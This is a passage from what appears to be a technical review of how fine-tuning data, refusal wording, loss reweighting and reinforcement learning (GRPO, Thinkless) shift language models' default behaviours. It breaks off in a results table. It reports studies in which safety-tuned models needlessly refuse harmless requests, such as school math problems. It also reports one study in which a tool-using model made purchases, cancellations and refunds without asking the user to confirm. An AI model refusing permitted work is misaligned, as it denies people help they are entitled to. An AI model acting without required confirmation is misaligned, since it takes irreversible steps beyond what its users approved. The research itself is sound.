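Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used GPT-4o to create a matched harmless version of each harmful training request by removing the harmful intent and keeping everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had its safety training removed. The harmless part of the fine-tuning data was either 248 of these matched requests or about 22,000 generic instructions.

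| Test | Before training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard dangerous-looking prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The generic examples did suspiciously badly here. The model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers refused 96% of school math problems, whereas a similar mixture in the Huawei experiment led to refusals of only 21% to 34% of the XSTest prompts. The researchers also detected refusals by keyword. The advantage of matched examples may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table, although they also reduced needless refusals under two other training methods.

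A further test by Xue and colleagues gives better evidence that similarity matters. They rewrote the matched requests to be less like the harmful ones, dropping details such as the filing cabinet. Refusals of general requests rose from 21% to 55% with a moderate rewrite and 60% with a looser one, which is about as high as with the generic examples. The share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 8% to about 4%.

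López-Ávila and colleagues built contrast pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same political subject. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data reduced refusals of harmless requests in new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. In a test of 1,539 pairs, the model made 443 fewer needless refusals and failed to refuse 64 more harmful requests, a ratio of about seven to one. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and on how often users make each kind of request. Training on the harmless requests also used a different loss that kept the model close to its original predictions, so the choice of examples may not explain the whole effect.

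The source of the harmless answers also mattered. In one comparison, replacing answers from an outside dataset with the model's own verified answers reduced XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%, though unsafe answers rose modestly.

Lookalike prompts don't always help. The Huawei researchers added the 250 XSTest prompts, with helpful answers, to their training data. On a different set of dangerous-looking prompts, the share answered rose from 34% to 53% for one model, stayed at 59% for another and fell from 72% to 69% for the third. The result may be weaker because the XSTest prompts, unlike those of Xue and colleagues, were not derived from the harmful requests in the training data.

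The Huawei team got better results from the same prompts by using them in a separate stage before fine-tuning. This stage trained the model to represent harmful prompts differently from prompts that only look dangerous. The three models then answered 71% to 85% of the prompts in that test. The share of safe responses to harmful requests changed by at most two percentage points in the two larger models and rose from 72% to 81% in the smallest.

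#### The wording of refusals

Another option is to rewrite the refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. They varied only how the refusals were built. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training refusals | XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
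| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 5% |

A refusal can decline a request without using a stock sentence. The model trained on refusals that gave only reasons explained that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous when asked how to do it. It gave instructions for blowing up a balloon, while the model trained with the stock sentence refused that request.

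Although "Thank you for asking!" has nothing to do with refusing, it did nearly as much harm as the stock refusal. This suggests that the harm comes partly from any fixed opening that appears only in refusals, which fits the earlier discussion of concentrated wording and early commitment. Varying the sentence or moving it to the end weakens the effect.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share hardly changed for questions with the other four words, except "money". The evidence from the "money" questions is weaker because the share answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen.

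Dropping the stock sentence reduced safety only slightly. It raised the rate of harmful answers by four percentage points on one test, MaliciousInstruct, and left it at 2% on another, AdvBench. On four sets of prompts designed to get around refusals, the rate averaged 20% with reasons alone and 21% with the stock sentence. For a company that already has a set of refusals, editing them is therefore one of the cheaper remedies to try.

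### Choosing the share of refusals

A dataset needs some examples of declining, and several studies of tool use have measured what happens as their share grows. *Magnet* (2025) varied the share most systematically. The researchers kept 20,000 single-turn examples and about 8,000 longer conversations fixed, and added between 2,000 and 10,000 requests that none of the available tools could serve, raising the share of such requests from 6.7% to 26.3%. As the share changed, the model got better at either recognizing unsuitable tools or completing longer conversations, and worse at the other. The best balance was at about 15% to 17%, but the researchers expect that figure to vary by task and model. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best mix differed for each dataset.

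For a very small model, there may be no good balance between calling tools and declining requests. The 500-million-parameter model in *HobbyLM* correctly declined 15.3% of requests that didn't fit its tools. When longer conversations made up 21% of its training data, this rose to 90.7%, but its accuracy on simple requests that did need a call fell from 22.7% to 0.7%. With only longer conversations, the figures were 95.3% and 0%. The model had learned to decline more often without learning which requests needed a call, and its developers chose to force a call whenever the user supplies tools.

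Training models to say "I don't know" involves the same trade-off. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain when they lacked the evidence to answer. The smaller model's correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that it could have answered from the evidence or its own knowledge. It abstained on the other 395. Before this fine-tuning, it had answered 43.2% of those correctly.

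Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't necessarily improve the decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tried to stop a model from calling tools for questions it could answer itself. The model made 0.94 calls per task before training, 0.95 after training on 900 examples and 1.00 after training on 6,000.

The kind of contrast the examples teach seems to matter more than their number. Kovalenko and Redchych's filtering of the dataset had restored the model's tool calling, but it had also removed many of the examples that taught the model to decline. Correct declines fell to 75.0%, from 88.8% before any fine-tuning. The researchers first added tasks in which the necessary tool was missing from the list, which left the figure at 75.0%. They then replaced 1,500 of the roughly 21,000 training examples with near misses, in which the available tools were on the right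 topic but couldn't do the job. Correct declines rose to 89.6%, and accuracy on requests that needed a call rose slightly, from 84.8% to 86.7%. There were more near misses than missing-tool tasks, which may have contributed to the improvement, but the near misses also resembled the test much more closely.

Adding the near misses had a side effect that the benchmark didn't measure. In 547 online-shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools, the model made 64 purchases, cancellations or refunds without asking the user to confirm, compared with 24 before the near misses were added and 7 before any fine-tuning. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that contrasting "call" with "decline" made the model better at choosing between those two, but less likely to give a third form of answer, asking the user first.

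## Reweighting the loss in supervised fine-tuning

The company can also leave its training answers as they are and change how much each one counts. Loss reweighting multiplies the loss of chosen examples or tokens by a number, which raises or lowers their influence on the model's parameters. It works much like repeating examples, but the weight can be a fraction and can apply to a single token.

### What a weight changes

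Suppose the company multiplies the loss by *w* wherever a training answer continues from the link to a verification step. If a share *q* of the answers in some situation continue, and the model gives the step a probability *p*, the average loss at that position is

$$-w\,q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of *p*:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=w\times\frac{q}{1-q}$$

So a weight of *w* multiplies the ideal odds of the step by *w*. The prior odds go from 1 to 9 to *w* to 9, and greedy decoding adds the step when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9/*w* instead of 9. The word "scheduled" has a likelihood ratio of 6, which is below the unweighted threshold of 9 but above the threshold of 3 that a weight of 3 produces. These are the expected results for 10,000 messages in the usual mix.

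| Weight | Probability of the step with the word | Probability without it | Needed steps included (of 1,000) | Unneeded steps added (of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 13% | 600 | 900 |
| 9 | 86% | 31% | 600 | 900 |
| 25 | 94% | 55% | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Any weight between 1.5 and about 20 gives the same greedy answers. Above 20 or so, the assistant adds the step to every message, which replaces one default with another. Weighting, like repeating examples, gives the model no better evidence about which messages need the step.

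With a weight of 3, the assistant gives the same greedy answers as the one trained on 1,000 extra full-form answers, so the change is again worthwhile only if omitting a needed step does more harm than adding an unnecessary one. If an omission does *w* times as much harm, adding the step is better when *wq* exceeds 1 − *q*, which is exactly when the model trained with weight *w* gives the step a probability above one half. The ideal weight is therefore the harm of an omission divided by the harm of an unnecessary addition. A team that uses a weight of 9 to balance the two forms is in effect treating an omission as nine times as harmful as an unnecessary addition.

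Weighting also makes the model's probabilities misleading. The assistant assigns the step a probability of 67% in situations where 40% of customers need it. If the company sends close cases to staff, it has to divide the model's odds by *w* before applying a threshold.

Varied wording can cancel the effect of a weight, just as it earlier made stock refusals the default. If the verification step opens equally often with "To", "Check" and "Open", each has a probability of about 22%, less than the end token's 33%. Having the staff begin every verification step with the same words would avoid this.

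#### Which tokens to weight

Full-form answers are mostly about things like backup schedules, so tripling the loss on whole answers also makes the assistant more likely to blame a schedule when a message is unclear. Weighting only the token after the link avoids this side effect.

The company can also use a weight to counter dilution, since the 10,000 form decisions make up only 0.65% of the training tokens. Multiplying the loss at these tokens by 20, in short and full answers alike, raises their share of the total weight to 11.5%. The ideal probabilities stay the same because both forms get the same weight, but training puts more emphasis on learning which messages need the step. To also favor the step, the company could use a weight of 60 where the step follows and 20 where the answer ends. Such large weights on so few tokens can make training unstable, so starting lower would be sensible.

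### Adjusting the decision after training

Taking logarithms of the odds formula shows that the company can get the same ideal effect without training the model again:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log w$$

Adding log *w* to the log-odds of a finished model is a form of logit adjustment. (Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.) After the link, the software adds up the probabilities of the step's possible openings, as in the earlier diagnosis. For a message with "scheduled", the total is 40%, so the log-odds are −0.41. Adding log 3, or 1.10, raises them to 0.69, which corresponds to 67%. The software starts the step because the adjusted log-odds are above zero. Comparing the total with the end token also solves the problem that the step can open in several ways.

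This is the same as adding the step whenever its original probability exceeds 25%. The company can try several thresholds on held-out messages in minutes, whereas each new training weight needs another training run. It shouldn't apply both corrections at full strength, because a training weight of 3 followed by an adjustment of log 3 acts like a weight of 9.

Logit adjustment requires access to the token probabilities and a known point at which the model chooses the form. It also does little when the model gives a form very low probability. At 0.1%, the log-odds are −6.9, and adding 1.10 raises them only to −5.8. Weighting rare examples more heavily in training might help here, because the larger updates could teach the model a cue it would otherwise miss.

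### Formulas for choosing weights

If the company can't estimate the relative harm of the two errors, it can base the weights on counts. Inverse-frequency weighting gives every group the same total influence. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the weight of each example in group *k* as

$$\frac{1}{K\,n_k}$$

where *K* is the number of groups and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the size of the group. In practice, one counts the examples of each form, applies the formula, and multiplies all the weights by the total number of examples so that they average 1. For the support data, this gives 0.56 for each short-form answer and 5 for each full-form one, a ratio of 9.

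That is often stronger than necessary. Raising *n<sub>k</sub>* to a power below 1 gives milder weights, and for the support data the square root gives a ratio of 3.

Effective-number weighting, which comes from image recognition, assumes that each additional example of a group adds less new information than the one before. The first example counts as 1, the second as β, the third as β², and so on. The effective number of examples, and the weight based on it, are

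$$E_k=\frac{1-\beta^{n_k}}{1-\beta},\qquad w_k\propto\frac{1}{E_k}$$

When β is 0, both groups have an effective size of 1 and get equal weights. As β approaches 1, the weights approach inverse frequency. The choice of β matters a lot, as the last two rows show.

| Rule | Full-form weight relative to short-form | Probability of the step after "scheduled" |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 40% |
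| Inverse frequency | 9 | 86% |
| Inverse square root | 3 | 67% |
| Inverse fourth root | 1.7 | 54% |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 1.6 | 51% |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 6.2 | 81% |

#### Focal loss

Focal loss, which CLarGen's detector also used, sets the weight of each token from the model's own confidence:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With γ at 2, a token to which the model assigns a probability of 95% has a weight of 0.0025, and one at 20% has a weight of 0.64. This reduces dilution, because routine text soon adds almost nothing to the loss. It also directs training toward wording that nobody could predict, such as which of two synonyms the staff happened to use.

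Focal loss alone doesn't move the threshold for the form decision. For messages where 40% of the training answers include the step, focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the model gives the step a probability of about 46%. That is closer to one half but still below it, so greedy decoding leaves the step out. To change the answer, the company would have to combine focal loss with a weight on the rare form.

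#### Weights by token role

Another approach assigns weights according to each token's role in the output. In *POTracker*, Phan, Chinthavali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to convert power outage reports into a standard XML format. One of their comparison methods gave XML tags a weight *w*<sub>tag</sub> and all other text a weight *w*<sub>text</sub>. It then rescaled the weights to average 1, so that the size of the loss, and therefore the effective learning rate, stayed about the same. Another method gave extra weight to tokens such as "<" and ">" wherever they appeared.

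| Method | Overall score | Tag structure |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.2% | 3.6% |
| Extra weight on markup characters | 15.9% | 3.5% |
| Extra weight on whole tags | 16.1% | 3.5% |
| Hand-written conversion rules | 61.5% | 79.0% |
| POTracker's own loss | 69.1% | 86.5% |

There is good reason to doubt two conclusions that the results seem to support, that token weights are useless and that the new loss works very well. POTracker's loss adds to ordinary cross-entropy a penalty of 0.5 × (1 − s), where s is the similarity between the model's decoded output and the reference. Training updates the parameters according to how a tiny change in them would change the loss. But POTracker decodes the output by choosing the most probable token at each position, and a tiny change almost never alters that choice. As described, then, the penalty makes the loss larger without affecting any update,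 so the method should train the same model as plain cross-entropy.

The comparison has no plain cross-entropy run that could settle this. The weighted models also scored the same as the untrained one, which is strange after training on hundreds of examples in a fixed format. A fault in those runs seems more likely than a failure of weighting. Even if the runs were sound, weighting the tags would not test a decision about whether to include something, because every report needs them.

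Ye and colleagues, whose method for separating boilerplate from reasoning came up earlier, provided better evidence in 2024. They let the weights change during training. If *L<sub>b</sub>* is the loss on boilerplate tokens and *L<sub>r</sub>* is the loss on reasoning tokens, the total loss is

$$\omega_b L_b+\omega_r L_r,\qquad \omega_r=\frac{e^{L_r/\tau}}{e^{L_b/\tau}+e^{L_r/\tau}},\qquad \omega_b=1-\omega_r$$

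With losses of 0.2 and 0.8 and τ at 1, reasoning gets a weight of 0.65. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises this to 0.77. As the losses get closer, the weights approach one half each.

These adaptive weights produced the 59.3 average on Llama 3 8B mentioned earlier, and a fixed weight on the same tokens scored 57.9. When regular expressions identified the boilerplate instead, the adaptive weights scored only 49.6, worse than plain fine-tuning. So choosing the right tokens mattered much more than adapting the weights. For the support assistant, this is a reason to mark the token after the link directly, which is easy when every answer has the same layout.

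### Training for the worst group

Adaptive weights can also follow whole groups of examples. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, tries to minimize the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It keeps a weight *q<sub>g</sub>* for each group *g* and updates it after every batch according to that group's loss *L<sub>g</sub>*:

$$q_g^{\text{new}}\propto q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}$$

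The weights always add up to 1, and η sets how fast they change. Suppose the support assistant has learned only the overall frequency of the step, so that its loss at the form decision is 0.11 for short-form answers and 2.30 for full-form answers. If both groups start at 50% and η is 0.1, the full-form weight rises to 55% after one update. It would reach 90% after ten updates if the losses stayed the same, but in practice the full-form loss falls as its weight grows, which slows the increase.

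*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on structured text. The models read messages between patients and clinicians and wrote JSON records with a code for the kind of communication, a more specific sub-code and the supporting words. Two of the nine codes made up over 65% of the labels, with 930 and 839 examples, and the rarest code had 26.

They saw three problems with standard group DRO. A rare group may have one example in a batch or none, so its measured loss varies a lot from batch to batch. Every group keeps some weight, even if the model has already learned it well. Because the weights must add up to 1, raising one group's weight lowers the others, including the weights of groups the model can still learn from.

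Their version, STaR-DRO, addresses these in stages. It first replaces each group's loss in the current batch with a running average, then divides that by the average over the groups in the batch. The result, *a<sub>g</sub>*, is above 1 for groups that are harder than average. The update is

$$q_g^{\text{new}}=\Bigl[\,q_g^{\,\alpha-1}+(\alpha-1)\,\eta\,a_g-\lambda\,\Bigr]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero, and λ is whatever number makes the new weights add up to 1. With α slightly above 1 (they used values up to 1.3), groups that stay easy can drop to exactly zero.

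Those weights don't multiply the loss directly. With *G* groups, STaR-DRO converts each weight into a multiplier:

$$m_g=1+(U-1)\left[\frac{G\,q_g-1}{G-1}\right]_{[0,1]}^{0.75}$$

The subscript means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. A group with no more than an equal share of the weight gets a multiplier of 1, so no group counts for less than it would in ordinary training. The maximum, *U*, was between 10 and 30. With nine groups and *U* at 10, a group with 20% of the weight gets a multiplier of 2.6. The researchers applied the multipliers to the tokens of each record entry, but only in the second and third of three passes through the data.

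These are the F1 scores for codes on the test messages.

| Llama model | Plain fine-tuning | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 |
| 3B | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 |
| 8B | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 |
| 70B | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 |

Standard group DRO lowered the score by an average of 1.91 points on the three smaller models, though it helped the largest. STaR-DRO raised the average over codes and sub-codes by 1.08 points compared with plain fine-tuning. Fodeh and colleagues write that the code and sub-code scores both improved on all four models, but the smallest model's code score fell very slightly.

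The multiplier seems to be the most important part. Removing it from the 3B version turned a gain of 1.13 points into a drop of 0.55. Without the running average, the gain shrank to 0.07. Stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, also lowered the loss in all nine groups.

The main limitation of STaR-DRO for correcting a default is that it gives more weight to groups with high loss, which may not be rare. In the 70B model, the largest drop in loss (50.2%) was on the second most common code. In the 3B model, rare codes already had a lower average loss than common ones under plain fine-tuning (0.313 against 0.358). Standard group DRO and STaR-DRO both reduced the loss on rare codes to about 0.286, so STaR-DRO's advantage was almost entirely on common codes. The researchers measured the effect on individual groups mainly by loss, which can fall without any missing label appearing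 in the output. The support assistant's full form does have a high loss, so STaR-DRO might suit it better.

### Weighting compared with sampling

A team can give rare examples more influence by weighting them more heavily or showing them more often. *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026) compared the two methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write the names of the species in photographs, using four datasets in which some species were much more common than others. For weighting, it used the inverse fourth root of each species' count. For sampling, in the three datasets with one species per image, it picked a species at random and then one of its images, so that all species had equal exposure. The table shows scores on the rarest species.

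| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Focal loss | Frequency weights | Balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrels (accuracy) | 42.9 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| Damselflies (accuracy) | 43.5 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 43.5 |
| Birds (accuracy) | 65.8 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| Insect pests (F1) | 23.8 | 31.1 | 28.4 | 37.3 |

Balanced sampling did best on three of the four datasets, though it lowered the scores for the most common species by 3 to 5 points on every dataset except the squirrels, where they rose. But sampling also rebalanced the data much more strongly than weighting did. The most common squirrel had 91 times as many images as the rarest. Sampling canceled that difference, while fourth-root weighting gave the rarest squirrel only about three times the weight of the most common one. Stronger rebalancing usually helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether sampling beats weighting at equal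 strength.

Park and colleagues' own method, TARS, applies weights in a later reinforcement learning stage. It multiplies each species' rarity by the fine-tuned model's error rate on that species, raises the product to a chosen power, and divides the result by the median over all species. As in STaR-DRO, no weight is below 1. Including the error rate avoids giving large weights to rare species that the model already recognizes.

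After plain fine-tuning, TARS raised rare-species scores by 3 to 6 points on all four datasets, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered them on three. On the squirrel, bird and pest datasets, balanced sampling alone still gave higher rare-species scores than plain fine-tuning followed by TARS. Combining balanced sampling with TARS gave the best results, with 60.3% on the rarest squirrels.

Naming a species differs from deciding whether to add a step, because every image needs a name. The comparison still suggests that a team should try simple rebalancing before a more elaborate method.

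### When weights stop working

The calculations so far assume that the assistant can't tell apart messages with the word "scheduled", even though only some of them need the step, so the weight determines which form it favors. A large model might instead learn to recognize every training message individually. It could then give the right form close to 100% of the time for each one, and changing the weight would have little effect on those messages.

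In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with loss weights that favored one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the networks strongly favored the class with the larger weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images they classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. The same happened when 5% of the training images had the wrong label, since the networks could memorize those too.

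When Byrd and Lipton dropped some of the examples in one class, the networks continued to favor the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. The effect of repeating examples should fade, as the effect of weighting does. New full-form answers avoid this problem because they give the model different messages to fit.

Zhai and colleagues proved a broader version of the result, showing that for linear models and extremely wide neural networks, training with weights ends at or near the same solution as training without them. Their proof covers weights that change during training, as long as each one converges to a value above zero. Standard group DRO behaved this way in their small experiment. Penalizing large parameters helps only if the penalty is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

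#### The role of the loss function

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem lies in the cross-entropy loss rather than in weighting itself. Let *z* be the margin, meaning the log-odds in favor of the correct answer. Once *z* is large, cross-entropy is close to *e*<sup>−z</sup>, and a weight has this effect:

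$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log w)}$$

A weight of 3 is therefore equivalent to lowering the margin by 1.1, whatever its size. That is a big change at a margin of 2 but a trivial one at 100, and margins keep growing as long as training continues. If the loss were 1/*z* instead, an example with a weight of 3 would need three times the margin of an example with a weight of 1 to reach the same loss, however large the margins became.

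Wang and colleagues tested a loss of this kind on unbalanced sets of images, training networks until they fitted every training example. Networks trained with the weighted version of this loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. Stopping training early also restored the effect of the weights under both losses. The simpler method of dropping examples from the larger groups and using ordinary cross-entropy was hard to beat.

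They also point out that the effect of adding a fixed correction to the logits during training fades for the same reason that the effect of a weight does. Applying logit adjustment after training avoids this problem because no later training can cancel it, but it still won't help much if the model has become extremely confident.

#### Does fine-tuning reach that point?

Language models usually go through their fine-tuning data one to three times, which is probably too few for the effect of the weights to disappear. Byrd and Lipton's most relevant test used BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. People normally fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes, but with the most extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes to settle. The weights clearly affected models after three passes in the STaR-DRO experiments and after three to five in Park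 and colleagues' tests.

On the other hand, a model with billions of parameters may memorize a small dataset faster than BERT did. During the first pass, the model hasn't yet had a chance to memorize the messages it sees, so fading is mainly a risk in later passes. The earlier check for memorization, comparing training answers with held-out ones, works here too. If the model gives the required step a probability of 98% on training messages and 30% on new ones, a larger weight will probably do little, and it would be better to stop earlier or write new examples.

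### Wrong labels on rare examples

Weighting the rare form also gives more weight to examples that use it by mistake. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 messages about a report's colors, none of which need a verification step, but the staff added one to 30 of the answers by mistake. Without weighting, the loss is lowest when the model gives the step a probability of 3% for such messages. That probability rises to 22% at a weight of 9 and 61% at a weight of 50, where the assistant would add the step every time under greedy decoding. In general, a mistake becomes the model's greedy answer when its share of the examples exceeds 1/(1 + *w*), which is half without weighting, a quarter at a weight of 3 and a tenth at a weight of 9.

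It also matters whether the company assigns weights by the form the message requires or by the form the answer has. If the software added an end token to the 300 full-form answers that a length limit cut off at the link, those answers now have a shorter form than their messages require, so the two methods could weight them differently.

| Weighting | Probability of the step after "scheduled" |
|---|---|
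| None | 28% |
| Weight of 3 on messages that require the step | 47% |
| Weight of 3 on answers that contain the step | 54% |

The first rule triples the weight of both the damaged and the good answers, and the model still defaults to the most common form. Repairing the 300 answers and then using a weight of 3 would bring the probability to 67%.

Methods that set weights based on the loss are especially prone to this problem. A mislabeled example keeps a high loss because it conflicts with similar examples, so focal loss gives it more weight. Group DRO likewise gives more weight to a group that contains many such examples. Neither method distinguishes examples the model hasn't learned yet from examples it shouldn't learn. Before using a large weight, the company should therefore have someone read as many of the heavily weighted examples as possible. With 1,000 full-form answers, reading all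 of them is realistic.

### Giving more weight to likely tokens

Some recent methods do the opposite of focal loss by giving less weight to low-probability tokens. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient.

| Model's probability for the training token | Cross-entropy weight | Focal loss weight (γ = 2) | DFT weight |
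|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |

DFT can help when the model is already good at the task and the training answers are noisy or merely different in style. If a staff member misspells a product name in a training answer, cross-entropy makes a large update toward the misspelling, and DFT makes a small one. DFT also makes a model that solves a math problem by its own sound method less likely to switch to the method in the training answer. The assumption is that an unlikely token is probably an accident or an arbitrary choice.

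The start of a verification step breaks that assumption, because it is unlikely and often correct. Take a situation in which a share *q* of the training answers include the step and the model gives it a probability *p*. The average push on the log-odds of the step is

$$\text{cross-entropy: } q-p\qquad\qquad\text{DFT: } p\,(1-p)\,(2q-1)$$

Cross-entropy stops changing *p* once it equals *q*, but DFT lowers *p* whenever *q* is below one half, no matter how low *p* already is. For messages with "scheduled", where *q* is 40%, DFT drives the probability of the step toward zero. The default is then built into the model's probabilities, so sampling or a lower threshold would no longer recover the step.

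If every training answer in some situation includes the step but the model starts by giving it a probability of 1%, DFT's gradient toward the step is initially 100 times smaller than that of cross-entropy. The model will eventually learn to include the step, but perhaps not in three passes over the training data.

DFT suppresses whatever is in the minority, right or wrong, so it would also protect a model against the mistakes in the previous example by pushing the 3% of needless steps toward zero. Weighting the rare form by *w* can reverse this, because the last factor in the DFT formula becomes *wq* − (1 − *q*). For "scheduled", any weight above 1.5 makes this factor positive, which moves the probability toward 100%.

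A company that wants DFT's tolerance of noisy wording could use DFT for ordinary text and keep cross-entropy, weighted if necessary, for the token after the link. This combination is inferred from the formulas and untested, so the company should compare its presence recall and false-addition rate with those of plain fine-tuning.

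## Correcting the default in preference and reinforcement training

Preference training and reinforcement learning compare answers instead of imitating them, so they can directly penalize an answer for missing a verification step. They can also make a model default to one form of answer, even if it used both forms sensibly before.

### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method from 2024, repeats four steps:

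1. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, often eight.
2. A reward function scores each answer.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score. The result is the answer's advantage. Many versions also divide it by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

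Suppose two of eight support answers include a needed verification step and score 1, while the other six leave it out and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each of the two good answers has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25.

In step 4, training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)$$

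*G* is the size of the group, *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to move a probability far in one update. Most versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

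GRPO can't reinforce a form of answer that the model never samples. If each answer has a 5% chance of using a rare form, 66% of groups of eight answers won't include it. All the answers in those groups get the same low score for form, so form has no effect on their advantages. At a 40% chance, this happens in only 2% of groups. A model with a strong default therefore needs some supervised training on the rare form before GRPO.

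The reward determines which form the model defaults to. Suppose the assistant still relies only on the word "scheduled", which marks messages with a 40% chance of needing the step. If the reward deducts 3 points for a missing step and 1 for an unnecessary one, adding the step loses 0.6 points on average and omitting it loses 1.2, so training pushes the assistant toward always adding it. If the reward deducts 1 point for either error, adding the step loses 0.6 and omitting it loses 0.4, so training pushes the probability of the step toward zero, as dynamic fine-tuning does.

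The reward also has to reflect the omission. The model judges in Fox and colleagues' experiment would be almost useless for this because they flagged incomplete notes hardly more often than correct ones.

### When the first token chooses the form

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, studied a model that uses its first token to choose between a long chain of reasoning and a short answer. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a long and a short answer to each math problem, so that it would start out using both forms. They then trained it with GRPO on about 40,000 problems. The reward was 1 for a correct short answer, somewhat less for a correct long answer, and −1 for a wrong answer.

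GRPO divides an answer's update by the answer's length in tokens. The marker's weight is 1/401, or 0.0025, when 400 tokens follow it, and 1/5,001, or 0.0002, when 5,000 tokens follow it. The same decision therefore counts about 12 times as much in the short answer.

Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 answers used in each update were long. The model gave short answers to easy and hard problems alike. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the slower updates on the long-answer marker.

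A short calculation supports them, with one qualification. Let *p* be the current probability of a long answer, and let *D* be how much more reward long answers earn than short ones on some problem. If an answer's length doesn't depend on whether it is correct, the average push on the log-odds of a long answer is

$$p(1-p)\,D\left[\frac{1-p}{n_{\text{long}}}+\frac{p}{n_{\text{short}}}\right]$$

Because the bracket is always positive, dividing by length changes the speed of learning on a given problem but never its direction. If short answers are 400 tokens and long ones are 5,000, the bracket is 0.0023 when 90% of answers are long and 0.0004 when 10% are. For the same difference in reward, a model therefore shifts from mostly long answers toward short ones about five times as fast as it can shift back from mostly short answers.

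Hard problems also have longer answers of both kinds. After the supervised stage, one version of the model's long answers averaged 18,880 tokens on competition problems and 3,423 on school math, while its short answers averaged 3,023 and 433. If both forms were equally likely, the school problems would have about seven times as much influence on the marker. Short answers do best on easy problems like the school ones, so the imbalance favors the short form overall.

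#### The decoupled loss

Fang and colleagues' solution gives the marker a fixed weight α and averages only the remaining *T* tokens:

$$\alpha L_0+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t$$

*L*<sub>0</sub> is the marker's term in the GRPO objective, and *L<sub>t</sub>* is the term for token *t*. The marker's weight, α, is set to 1/1000. This is five times its previous weight in a 5,000-token answer but less than half its previous weight in a 400-token answer, so the main effect is to give the marker the same weight in both.

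With a much larger α of 0.5, the model learned to choose between short and long answers too quickly. It assigned problems to the long form because training had not yet improved its short answers. With α at 1/1000, the share of long answers first rose and then fell as the short answers improved.

These are the results on four math tests, compared with the original model, which always reasons at length.

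| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Thinkless | Tokens, original | Tokens, Thinkless | Share of long answers, Thinkless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |
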